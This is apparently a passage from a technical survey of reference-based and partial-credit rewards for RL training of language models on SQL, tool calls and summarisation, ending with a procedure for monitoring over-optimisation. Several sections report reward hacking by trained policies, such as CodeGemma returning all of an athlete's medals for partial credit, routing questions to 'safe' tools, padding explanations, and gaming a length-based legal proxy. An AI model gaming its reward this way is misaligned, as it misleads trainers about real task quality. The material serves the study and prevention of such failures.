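Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the main reward wherever tests are available, including for program repair and translation between programming languages. They allow similarity as an auxiliary signal alongside tests for tasks such as writing programs from a description or resolving issues, where it can supplement sparse test results, help rank candidates or steady training. They recommend similarity as the main reward for code completion and for describing code in words. Their advice largely follows what the surveyed papers did, and few of the results above directly compare tests with similarity on the same repair data.

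Whether similarity works as a reward seems to depend more on how much freedom the task leaves than on whether the output is code. In repair, most of the program already exists and the fix changes a few lines. In an update to a new library version, the old code and the release note almost determine the answer. Policies trained on similarity passed more tests in both settings, which they could not have done by learning appearance alone. For such tasks, similarity is a usable substitute when no tests will run, especially if a model judges the match or the trainers discard groups in which no output is close to the reference.

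A programming exercise leaves the whole design open, so one reference solution gives little information about the others that would work. The results on standalone problems give no good reason to use similarity as the main reward for them. When tests exist, the reward scheme in *CWM* is safer because it always scores a working program above a failing one and uses similarity only to rank the failing programs.

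Trainers who use similarity rewards still need tests to find out whether training worked. SWE-RL, *ReCode* and both Nemotron-Cascade projects trained on similarity or a model's judgement but measured progress by running code. Running code for evaluation takes far fewer containers than running it during training, since SWE-bench Verified has only 500 issues.

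## Rewarding output that runs and output that is correct

Database queries avoid the main obstacle to rewarding code by running it, because they need no container and most finish within seconds. Trainers can run each rollout's query and the gold query on the same database and compare the results. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every query is wrong, so many text-to-SQL rewards give some credit to wrong queries that run or that resemble the gold query. This credit can teach a policy to write queries that run without teaching it to answer more questions correctly.

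### The parts of a composite SQL reward

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, trained models with a weighted sum of six scores:

| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 1 if the result equals the gold query's, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| Judge | A language model's comparison with the gold query, for wrong queries only | 2 |
| Syntax | 1 if the query runs | 1 |
| Schema overlap | Similarity of the tables and columns that the two queries use | 1 |
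| N-gram overlap | Similarity of their pairs of neighbouring tokens | 1 |
| Format | 1 if the reasoning and the query are in the required tags | 1 |

Both overlap scores use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

In the earlier example about female students, the gold query counts the rows of `students` where `gender = 'F'`. Here are two rollouts:

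```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'Female';
SELECT SUM(gender = 'F') FROM students;
```

The first query is wrong. The second is right in database systems such as SQLite, where a true comparison counts as 1. Both use the same table and column as the gold query, so their schema overlap is 1. But the wrong query shares 9 of 11 token pairs with the gold query (0.82), while the right one shares only 4 of 14 (0.29). The execution score more than offsets this gap, bringing the totals before the judge's score to 3.82 for the wrong query and 6.29 for the right one. Full marks from the judge would raise the wrong query only to 5.82.

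Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a right one. The published weights don't quite guarantee this. A right query that uses different tables from the gold query could score little more than 5 if the judge adds nothing to right queries, while a near-copy of the gold query with one wrong value could score almost 6 if the judge is lenient.

*ReEx-SQL* bases partial credit only on the share of the gold query's tables and columns that the rollout uses, so it does not penalise an unnecessary extra table. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) compares the results instead of the queries, so a correct query gets full marks however it is written. Its score averages the share of returned columns that belong in the answer, the share of required columns that the query returned, and the agreement in the number of rows. In the paper's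 example, a query that returns an unwanted surname column and omits a filter scores 0.5, 1 and 0.4, for an average of 0.63.

In *TRUST-SQL*, the policy starts without a description of the database. It looks up tables, commits to the ones it needs, and then writes a query. Following the required steps earns 0.1 on top of the execution reward described earlier, which is 1.0, 0.2 or 0. The choice of tables has a separate reward, whose advantage applies only to the tokens up to the point where the policy commits. This separation improved accuracy by a relative 9.9% over standard GRPO on BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about realistic databases.

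### How GRPO rescales partial credit

A query that runs but is wrong earns a reward of 0.2, one-fifth of the reward for a correct one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove that proportion entirely, as it did in the earlier group of four.

Suppose that one of $G$ rollouts runs but returns the wrong result, earning partial credit $c$, and the others all fail and earn 0. The mean reward is $c/G$, and the standard deviation is $c\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage of the query that runs is therefore

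$$A=\frac{c-c/G}{c\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The credit $c$ cancels. In a group of eight, the advantage is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, whether $c$ is 0.2, 0.01 or 1.

If the group also contains one right answer, the rewards are 1, 0.2 and six zeros, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.328. The advantages are about 2.59 for the right query, 0.15 for the one that runs but is wrong, and −0.46 for each of the rest. The table gives the advantages for several groups of eight under the *TRUST-SQL* execution reward.

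| Group | Right query | Runs, wrong result | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One runs wrongly, seven fail | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four run wrongly, four fail | – | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| All eight run wrongly | – | 0 | – |
| One right, one runs wrongly, six fail | 2.59 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| One right, seven run wrongly | 2.65 | −0.38 | – |

Partial credit therefore affects training most on prompts the model can't yet solve. On those prompts, training pushes the policy towards any query that runs as strongly as it pushes towards a correct query on other prompts. This helps if a running query is a step towards a correct one, but the policy can also learn to write simple queries that usually run but rarely answer the question. Once all eight queries run, partial credit has no further effect.

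The size of the credit starts to matter when the group contains a correct query. Suppose one query is correct, one runs but is wrong, and six fail to run. The wrong query that runs has a positive advantage only if its credit exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14. *TRUST-SQL* gives 0.2, which is above that threshold. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1, which is below it, so its reward slightly discourages that query in such a group.

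Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the intended proportion between partial and full credit. Among seven failures, a query with credit of 0.2 gets an advantage of 0.175, and a correct query gets 0.875. A 2026 version of *Think2SQL* reports that the effect of partial credit depends on how training scales the advantages and on the size of the model, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

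### More queries that run, but no more right answers

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, on questions about athletes and their medals. They used the correct answers as references and no gold queries. A query that failed lost 100 points, and one that ran gained 1. A partly correct result earned up to 100 more, and an exact match earned a bonus of 1,000. These are the results on 578 test questions:

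| Model | Failed queries, before | Failed queries, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLCoder | 147 | 85 | 182 | 288 |
| CodeGemma | 64 | 26 | 286 | 287 |

CodeGemma wrote 38 fewer failing queries but answered only one more question correctly. On 699 questions about altered versions of the tables, its failing queries fell from 100 to 52, but its correct answers fell from 298 to 295. SQLCoder improved on both measures in both tests, so the same reward can improve accuracy in one model and only execution success in another.

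CodeGemma also learned to exploit the partial credit. When a question asked in which city an athlete had won the most medals, its query returned all the athlete's medals, with the city, tournament and format of each. This earned 101 points, and the model could reuse the query for other questions by changing the name.

The 1,000-point bonus had no more effect than a one-point difference would have, because Kulkarni and Srikumar sampled only two queries per question. When the rewards in a group of two differ, GRPO always gives the better query +1 and the worse one −1. If neither query was right, one that returned everything could still earn the full +1. Kulkarni and Srikumar did not include a run without credit for partial results, so we can't tell how much of CodeGemma's stagnation came from returning everything.

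Pourreza and colleagues compared rewards with and without credit for queries that run, using a 7-billion-parameter model and the 1,534 development questions in BIRD. Adding the credit to the execution reward raised the share of queries that ran from 95.04% to 96.41%, about 21 more queries. Accuracy rose from 62.32% to 62.84%, or eight more questions. When the prompt contained only the tables and columns the question needed, accuracy rose by one question. The credit had little room to help because 95% of the queries already ran without it.

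In a pilot study for *TRUST-SQL*, invented tables or columns accounted for 26.4% of an untrained model's unsuccessful attempts. Making the model test its query and commit to tables it had verified reduced this share to 2.8%, but the number of queries that used the right tables with the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330. A reward for running does not penalise those errors, because such queries already run.

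Some systems let the policy revise its query over several turns. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy for turning a query that fails into one that runs, and for ending closer to the gold query than it began. On their own, these terms would encourage the policy to start with a bad query, so *Progress-SQL* also reduces the reward for a correct result with each extra turn and sets the weights so that the highest possible total generally falls as the policy takes more turns.

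### Wrong queries that return the right rows

Comparing results on one database can also reward a wrong query. Suppose the task is to count female students, and every female student in the `students` table has the title "Ms". A query that counts the rows with that title returns the right number and earns full reward, but it would return the wrong number if a female student registered as "Dr".

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues list filtering on the wrong column among the errors that a result-based reward can miss, along with unneeded subqueries and unneeded joins like the one described earlier. Filtering on the wrong column can do more damage than the other two because the answer becomes wrong when the data change.

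They also estimated how much the average reward differs between queries with and without each type of error, using automatic error detectors and published results on BIRD for four existing text-to-SQL systems. With a reward based only on the result, the difference was 0.52 for errors in filter conditions but 0.08 for structural errors such as unneeded subqueries. Adding the partial scores from *Reasoning-SQL* raised the difference for structural errors only to 0.10, but raised it from 0.35 to 0.48 for wrong tables and columns.

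The estimates are rough because the detectors make mistakes and none of the four systems used reinforcement learning. Still, they suggest that many of these errors go unnoticed. In the most accurate system, nearly half of the joins that the detector flagged as unnecessarily complicated were in queries that returned the right result.

In the toy simulation described earlier, Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues also tried a case in which 30% of join errors changed the result. After 500 steps, the result-based reward had cut join errors from 20% of queries to 5.4%, while a reward that also included direct checks for them had cut them to 2.1%. When those checks missed 10% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of sound queries, join errors still fell to 3.3%. Even unreliable checks could therefore help, although the researchers did not confirm this on a language model. They estimate that simple database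 checks, which take about 30 milliseconds per query, could catch 45% to 60% of errors in meaning.

Trainers can prevent some false agreements by removing examples before training. If the gold query returns no rows, any query with an impossible filter matches it. Yao and colleagues dropped such examples, along with a few whose queries ran for more than five seconds. This removed about 1,400 questions from BIRD's training set and 1,700 from that of Spider, another collection of questions and databases.

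Another safeguard is to run both queries on several versions of the database with different contents, since their results are unlikely to match on all of them by coincidence. Researchers call this measure test-suite accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use it to evaluate their model on Spider, where test-suite accuracy rose by 6.3 points. In training, however, they reward the policy for matching the gold result on a single database, so a coincidental match can still earn full reward.

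### Plain correctness against partial credit

Yao and colleagues argue for rewarding little besides the right result. They found that more detailed rewards made models "lazy", meaning that the models collected easy partial credit instead of working towards a right answer. They give no figures for these trials. Their own reward still gives some credit for running, with 1 for the right result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues leave out the 0.1 when they describe this reward as execution-only.

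Pourreza and colleagues argue that the right result alone is too rare a signal, because it treats a nearly correct query like a hopeless one. Their ablation with the 7-billion-parameter model supports partial credit, but the differences are small:

| Training reward | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.73% |
| Execution | 62.32% |
| Execution and syntax | 62.84% |
| Also schema overlap | 63.10% |
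| Also n-gram overlap | 63.75% |
| All, including the judge | 64.01% |
| Judge alone | 63.75% |

Adding all the partial scores to the execution reward raises accuracy by 1.69 points, or 26 questions. Each addition contributes between four and ten questions, a gain that chance could easily produce. The comparison covers only BIRD, so it doesn't show whether the partial scores help on other databases.

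Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by retraining a 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD with their plain reward and comparing its scores with those published for *Reasoning-SQL*. The tests included Spider and Spider-DK, a variant whose questions require some outside knowledge. They report that the model trained with the plain reward scored 2.3 points higher on BIRD, 5.8 on Spider and 2.1 on Spider-DK.

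The BIRD figure they used for *Reasoning-SQL*, 64.21%, appears to be a mistake. Pourreza and colleagues report that score for an untrained model prompted with examples of the trained model's reasoning. The trained model scored 65.31%, which cuts the lead to 1.2 points. The two projects also tested their models differently, and their scores for the same untrained model are far apart:

| Model | BIRD | Spider | Spider-DK |
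|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit: untrained | 63.1% | 79.4% | 71.4% |
| Partial credit: trained | 65.3% | 81.4% | 73.0% |
| *Gain* | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain reward: untrained | 61.5% | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| Plain reward: trained | 66.5% | 87.2% | 75.1% |
| *Gain* | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The project using the plain reward already led on Spider before training. That project improved more over its starting score on BIRD, the source of the training questions, while the project using partial credit improved at least as much on the other two benchmarks. The projects also filtered their training data differently, and *Reasoning-SQL* used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select the relevant tables and columns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either reward generalises better.

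The training questions may matter more than the choice between these rewards. Yao and colleagues used the plain reward to train OmniSQL-7B, which had already undergone SFT on SQL, on two datasets. They tested it on six benchmarks, including EHRSQL (health records) and ScienceBenchmark (scientific databases).

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on BIRD | Trained on BIRD, Spider and synthetic questions |
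|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 63.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Spider | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Spider 2.0 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Spider-DK | 76.1 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| EHRSQL | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 50.2 | 50.5 | 51.8 |
| *Average* | 54.4 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training on BIRD alone raised the BIRD score by 3.7 points but left the average unchanged. Most of the starting scores come from OmniSQL's paper, so differences in the prompt may hide a small gain or loss. Broader training data raised the average by 1.4 points and barely changed the BIRD score. The final 7-billion-parameter model, which also used a better prompt, beat OmniSQL by 5.0 points on BIRD but by only 1.8 on EHRSQL and 1.6 on ScienceBenchmark.

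A result-based reward can produce strong models. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), Databricks trained a 32-billion-parameter model on BIRD alone with simple verifiable rewards and reached 73.56% on the benchmark's test set. The best model in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* had reached 71.83%. Papicchio and colleagues, however, found that partial credit based on the returned data worked better than a 0-or-1 reward, especially for small models. Small models fail on more of their training prompts, and partial credit has the most influence on those prompts.

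### Tool calls and the cost of matching one sequence

A language model uses tools by writing function calls, such as a restaurant search, with a value for each parameter. A hard question may need several calls, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. Trainers can compare the model's calls with a reference list, or compare only its final answer with a reference answer. *MATCH* (2026) describes some rewards for calls that are all-or-nothing, others that give separate credit for names and parameters, and one that becomes stricter or looser during training.

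*ToolRL* (2025) gives 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for agreement with a reference list. It scores the overlap in tool names, the overlap in parameter names and the number of parameter values that match. A program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$. In the version that *GDPO* (2026) writes out, the correctness reward is

$$6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}}-3,\qquad S_{\max}=1+n+k,$$

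where $n$ is the number of reference calls and $k$ is the total number of parameters in them.

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give the example of a request for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2. The reference searches the city, then filters by cuisine and then by rating. A policy that filters by rating before cuisine gets the same restaurants. The reference has three calls and five parameters, so the maximum match score is 9. The policy scores 7 because each filter takes its input from a different earlier call than in the reference, so its reward is 1.67 instead of 3.

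Suppose another rollout follows the reference order but sets the minimum rating to 4.0. Only one value is wrong, so it scores 8 out of 9 and gets a reward of 2.33, although it may return restaurants the user didn't want. If these were the only two rollouts, GRPO would give the correct rollout an advantage of −1 and the incorrect one +1. Longer tasks usually have more valid solutions, so more of them will fail to match a single reference list.

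TIER avoids the reference list by checking the calls against the tools' own specifications and then running them. Its reward has a maximum of 10, which the program scales to 1:

- Format, 1 point: the program can read the list of calls.
- Schema, 3 points: one each for valid tool names, parameter names and data types. Every parameter mismatch costs 0.25, as does every type mismatch.
- Execution, 1 point: every call runs without error.
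- Answer, 5 points: the final output matches the expected answer.

TIER is still a reference-based reward, because trainers need a correct answer for each question, though not a correct route to it. Kulkarni and colleagues report that when the answer had a lower weight, the policy learned to satisfy the other checks without answering correctly, and training then stalled, but they did not test a range of weights. Even with the chosen weights, a wrong answer can earn half the maximum reward. In a group with no right answers, the answer's weight of 5 has no effect, and the other checks alone determine which rollouts GRPO reinforces.

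The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on DepthBench, a set of questions that need up to six dependent tool calls. No tool from the training questions appeared in the test, either as a needed tool or as a distraction. The table gives accuracy in per cent, overall and by number of calls.

| Reward | Overall | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.51 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
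| Format and answer | 66.15 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.58 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Format, answer and schema | 71.28 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 22.22 | 0 |
| ToolRL's match to a reference list | 67.49 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 24.44 | 0 |
| Full TIER reward | 98.57 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 93.33 | 90.00 |

Adding credit for execution without schema checks lowered overall accuracy by 2.57 points. Accuracy rose slightly on questions with two calls but fell seven points on those with one, which are much more common in the test. The researchers read rollouts from this run and found that the policy was sending most questions to a few "safe" tools that rarely failed, and giving wrong answers. They say schema checks prevent this, but the checks alone don't fully explain the improvement, because a safe tool called with valid parameters would pass them too.

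The full reward's success fits the earlier arithmetic about partial credit. The untrained model never solved a question that needed more than one call, so rewarding only the format and the answer would rarely give its attempts different scores. The model in Pourreza and colleagues' ablation could already answer 58.73% of the BIRD questions before training, so partial credit could add much less there.

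Worked examples in the prompt may also help overcome this obstacle. With three of them, the untrained model reached 79.56% overall and 72.12% on questions with two calls, better than training with any of the partial rewards achieved. Starting reinforcement learning from that prompt might have produced enough right answers for the model to learn from the simpler rewards.

The full reward's lead over the simple reward was much smaller on other benchmarks. The researchers tested the trained models on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v3), which has different tools and its own scoring method.

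| Training | Overall | Several turns | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.31 | 33.38 | 79.08 |
| Format and answer | 66.30 | 34.00 | 83.56 |
| ToolRL's match to a reference list | 37.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Full TIER reward | 68.92 | 39.12 | 87.65 |

TIER leads the simple reward by 2.6 points here, compared with 32.4 on DepthBench. It also beats SFT, which scored 61.47. The model trained with ToolRL's reward almost always called a tool, even when none was suitable. Punishing alternative sequences doesn't obviously explain this, and on DepthBench the same kind of training produced 92.16% accuracy on questions that no tool could answer. The failure may be due more to this particular training run than to matching references in general.

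NestFUL tests nested calls and counts them as correct only if they run and match its reference exactly. TIER scored 68.4% and ToolRL 47.6%, even though ToolRL trains the policy to match a reference. With three examples in the prompt, the TIER model reached 75%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each reached 60%. Neither comparison includes the untrained Qwen3-8B, so they don't show how much TIER improved it.

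TIER also has to run the policy's calls throughout training. DepthBench makes this easy because its tools are simulations that return the same result every time. With real tools, failed attempts may cost money, reach a usage limit or do something irreversible, such as booking a hotel. Matching calls against a reference list doesn't require running them, so it may remain useful for such tools despite its bias against other valid solutions.

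## Telling when the reward rises but the task does not improve

In the experiment on medal questions, CodeGemma learned to avoid writing queries that failed, as its reward encouraged, but it answered only one more question correctly. A trainer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was a success. To catch such cases, a trainer needs a second measure of quality and some idea of how the reward can go wrong.

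### What counts as over-optimisation

A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for the quality the trainer wants. Over-optimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but that quality stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi call a stall a plateau and a fall a divergence. Lambert uses "over-optimisation" only for cases where quality first improves and then gets worse.

A gap between the training reward and the task score isn't enough to show over-optimisation. If a lenient judge adds 0.1 to every answer's score, the reward is too high throughout training, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the extra 0.1 doesn't affect what the policy learns. An overfitted policy earns a high reward on its training prompts and a low one on new prompts, whereas an over-optimised policy can earn a high reward on both. Applying the training reward to held-out prompts can therefore reveal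 overfitting but not over-optimisation.

The reward can rise without the task improving when the comparison function scores the wrong feature, as the format-only reward did. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious case. The model being trained explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and an exact algorithm lists the features of the request that decided the outcome. One proxy reward measured recall, the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites. If three features decide the case and the explanation cites those three and five others, recall is 1 but precision is only 3/8, and the exact reward, which combines the two, is about 0.55. Training on recall raised the proxy to 0.974, while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692 and the average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Training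 on the exact reward raised the exact reward to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

The reference may be wrong or too narrow. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of text-to-SQL questions, 62% of which had annotation errors. References can also go out of date. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one rule from their access-control program, its decision changed in 10.1% of all possible cases. A stricter comparison function makes this problem worse because it enforces the faulty reference more reliably. A held-out test with the same kind of fault won't reveal the problem, since a policy that learns the fault also scores better on the test.

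The third cause is that the policy starts to produce outputs on which nobody has checked the score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the overlap measure ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. A learned reward model still agreed with the labellers on 62% of those comparisons, although better summaries may be harder to tell apart. Learned reward models also lose accuracy during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, of two reward models with similar initial accuracy, the one with 1 billion parameters lost accuracy faster than the one with 2.8 billion.

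### BLEU and ROUGE as early rewards

Researchers ran into these problems with overlap rewards well before GRPO. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first to reproduce reference translations and then with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. GLEU pools all runs of one to four tokens and takes the smaller of two fractions, the share of the output's runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's runs that match the output. In the earlier example about the train to Leeds, GLEU would give 0.77 to the sentence with the wrong time and 0.40 to the correct paraphrase, so it has the same flaw as BLEU.

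*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used ROUGE-L, which looks for words that the summary and the reference share in the same order. The researchers trained one model on this reward alone and another on a mixture of the reward and imitation. Both projects then asked people to rate the results:

| Training | Overlap score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: imitation | BLEU 40.35 | 4.46 out of 6 |
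| Translation: then reinforcement learning | BLEU 41.16 | 4.44 out of 6 |
| Summaries: imitation | ROUGE-1 38.30 | Readability 6.76, relevance 7.14 out of 10 |
| Summaries: reinforcement learning | ROUGE-1 41.16 | Readability 4.18, relevance 6.32 |
| Summaries: both together | ROUGE-1 39.87 | Readability 7.04, relevance 7.45 |

The translation result shows a plateau at most, since a difference of 0.02 over 500 sentences is no evidence of harm. The researchers suggest that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, but they still left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data. On English to German, even the BLEU gain didn't carry over to the test set. The score rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell by 0.07 on the test set.

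The summaries got worse: five people rated each of 100 summaries per model, and readability fell by 2.58 points. One summary from the reward-only model scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article, yet it included fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding imitation to the objective restored readability and kept part of the ROUGE gain. Chang and colleagues got much better results with BLEU on current models, which suggests that the damage also depends on the starting model and the prompts.

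*Learning to summarize from human feedback* varied the strength of optimisation by sampling different numbers of summaries for each article and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number grew, human preference for the chosen summary peaked sooner and at a lower level when the score was ROUGE than when it came from a learned reward model. But when policies were trained hard enough against an early version of the reward model, its scores for their summaries were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

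### The curve for learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls during training. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's rankings of pairs of answers, then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

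They expressed distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains early on and $\beta$ how quickly further movement erodes the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ as invented values. The gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5, and the policy is back to its starting quality when $d$ reaches 12.2. If $\beta$ is 0.5 instead, the peak is only 1.36 and comes at 2.7. In terms of KL divergence, the best stopping point moves from 20 to 7.4.

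Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs that the proxy was trained to score. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy.

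Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem. The size of the policy barely mattered, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

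*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall in quality than for the exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

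Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. They prove that the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further raises the bound no more. Because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Their experiments fit this form closely, but the policies in them came from choosing among or reweighting sampled responses, not from GRPO.

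All these results concern learned rewards. An exact-match verifier or an n-gram count is not trained on comparisons, so the formula's $M$ does not apply, and no study here fits Gao's curve to such a reward. Huang and colleagues compared their training rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts at each checkpoint, and the rule-based verifier's rewards stayed close to those verdicts throughout training.

No single limit on how far a policy moves from its starting model is safe in general. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) trained a policy to write code against a fixed reward model that scored surface features and syntax. This proxy reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The reward from running the code rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, by which time the policy was writing useless answers of about 17 tokens. Its KL divergence from the starting model was only 1.35. This was a single run, but it shows why trainers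 need to measure where the reward from running the code peaks.

### *Better Call Reward*: two curves from one run

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad proxy reward. The proxy added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. They also logged a true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but did not use it in training.

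Over 476 steps, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. To put a number on the divergence, Sahoo and Shenk define a regret gap:

$$\text{RG}_t=(P_t-P_0)-\alpha\,(Q_t-Q_0).$$

Here $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the smoothed proxy and true rewards at step $t$, and $\alpha$ converts one scale to the other. The final gap was 1.097, so the proxy had risen about 1.1 points more than the change in true reward explains. The exact figure deserves little weight, because $\alpha$ was estimated from the first tenth of training on the assumption that the two rewards still moved together. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45.

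The flat true reward also obscures most of the damage. On a larger test of 320 questions, the starting model got 50.0% right, got 40.0% wrong and gave no usable answer to the rest, so its average true reward was 0.10. After training, it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. The true reward changed little despite the large drop in accuracy because the starting model's right and wrong answers had nearly cancelled out, and the trained model rarely gave a usable answer.

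Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention. They argue that never answering is optimal when the reward depends only on surface features and carries no penalty for silence. Their logs also support a simpler explanation, that many responses may have reached the 256-token limit before giving the answer, which the prompt asked for at the end. The proxy kept rising with length beyond that limit, and the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher limit, which would help separate the two explanations.

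A score designed to detect lawyerly-sounding responses did not work as a warning. It depended almost entirely on response length, so it rose along with the proxy and clustered near its maximum.

The proxy in this run was not reference-based, because it did not compare the response with a gold answer. An exact-match reward would have given 0 to every response that ended before its answer. But the logging method and the lesson about missing answers apply to any reward. Reference-based rewards can also encourage longer responses, as happened when Jiang and colleagues counted keywords in any order.

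### A monitoring procedure

Together, these studies suggest a routine for a training run:

1. **Test the reward before training.** Write or collect answers of known quality, including padded, incomplete and empty ones, and count how often the reward prefers the worse of two. In Arunkumar and colleagues' test, the recall reward did so in 13% of pairs. A reward that checked only the final decision did so in 50%, counting ties as half. The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Random mistakes in reading 15% of the features gave a similar rate to the recall reward, 14%, but noisy rewards did not teach the policy to pad its explanations.

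2. **Log an independent measure that has no effect on training.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which concerns judges that score answers against a list of criteria, offers a workable recipe. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those in training. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two, and the share of criteria that only the training judge considers met. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make one curve fall while the other rises. That is true only while the bias stays fixed, so people should still check some of the answers. For a reference-based reward, the independent measure should also use different references or tests.

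3. **Track how well the reward and the independent measure agree.** GRPO uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation should be calculated within each group. A correlation across all prompts can look healthy merely because easy prompts score well on both. It's also worth logging how many groups have identical rewards. With the decision-only reward, Arunkumar and colleagues' policy had nothing to learn from on 137 of 150 steps, although the reward stood at its maximum.

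4. **Read the highest-scoring outputs.** The most useful ones are those that the independent measure marks down. Gupta and Joshi cite a run against a yes-or-no judge in which 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty, which anyone reading them would have seen at once.

5. **Watch length and distance from the starting model.** Length gave a clear signal in *Better Call Reward*, where responses grew to the limit, and in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, where they shrank to almost nothing. It gave none in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, whose policies padded the list of features without writing unusually long explanations. A sudden jump in KL divergence may point to a bug, according to Lambert, but a small value is no reassurance.

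6. **Stop on the independent measure.** Keep the checkpoint where it peaks, even if the reward is still rising, and report the final result on a third test. Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky scores, so the measure that picked the checkpoint will slightly overstate its quality.

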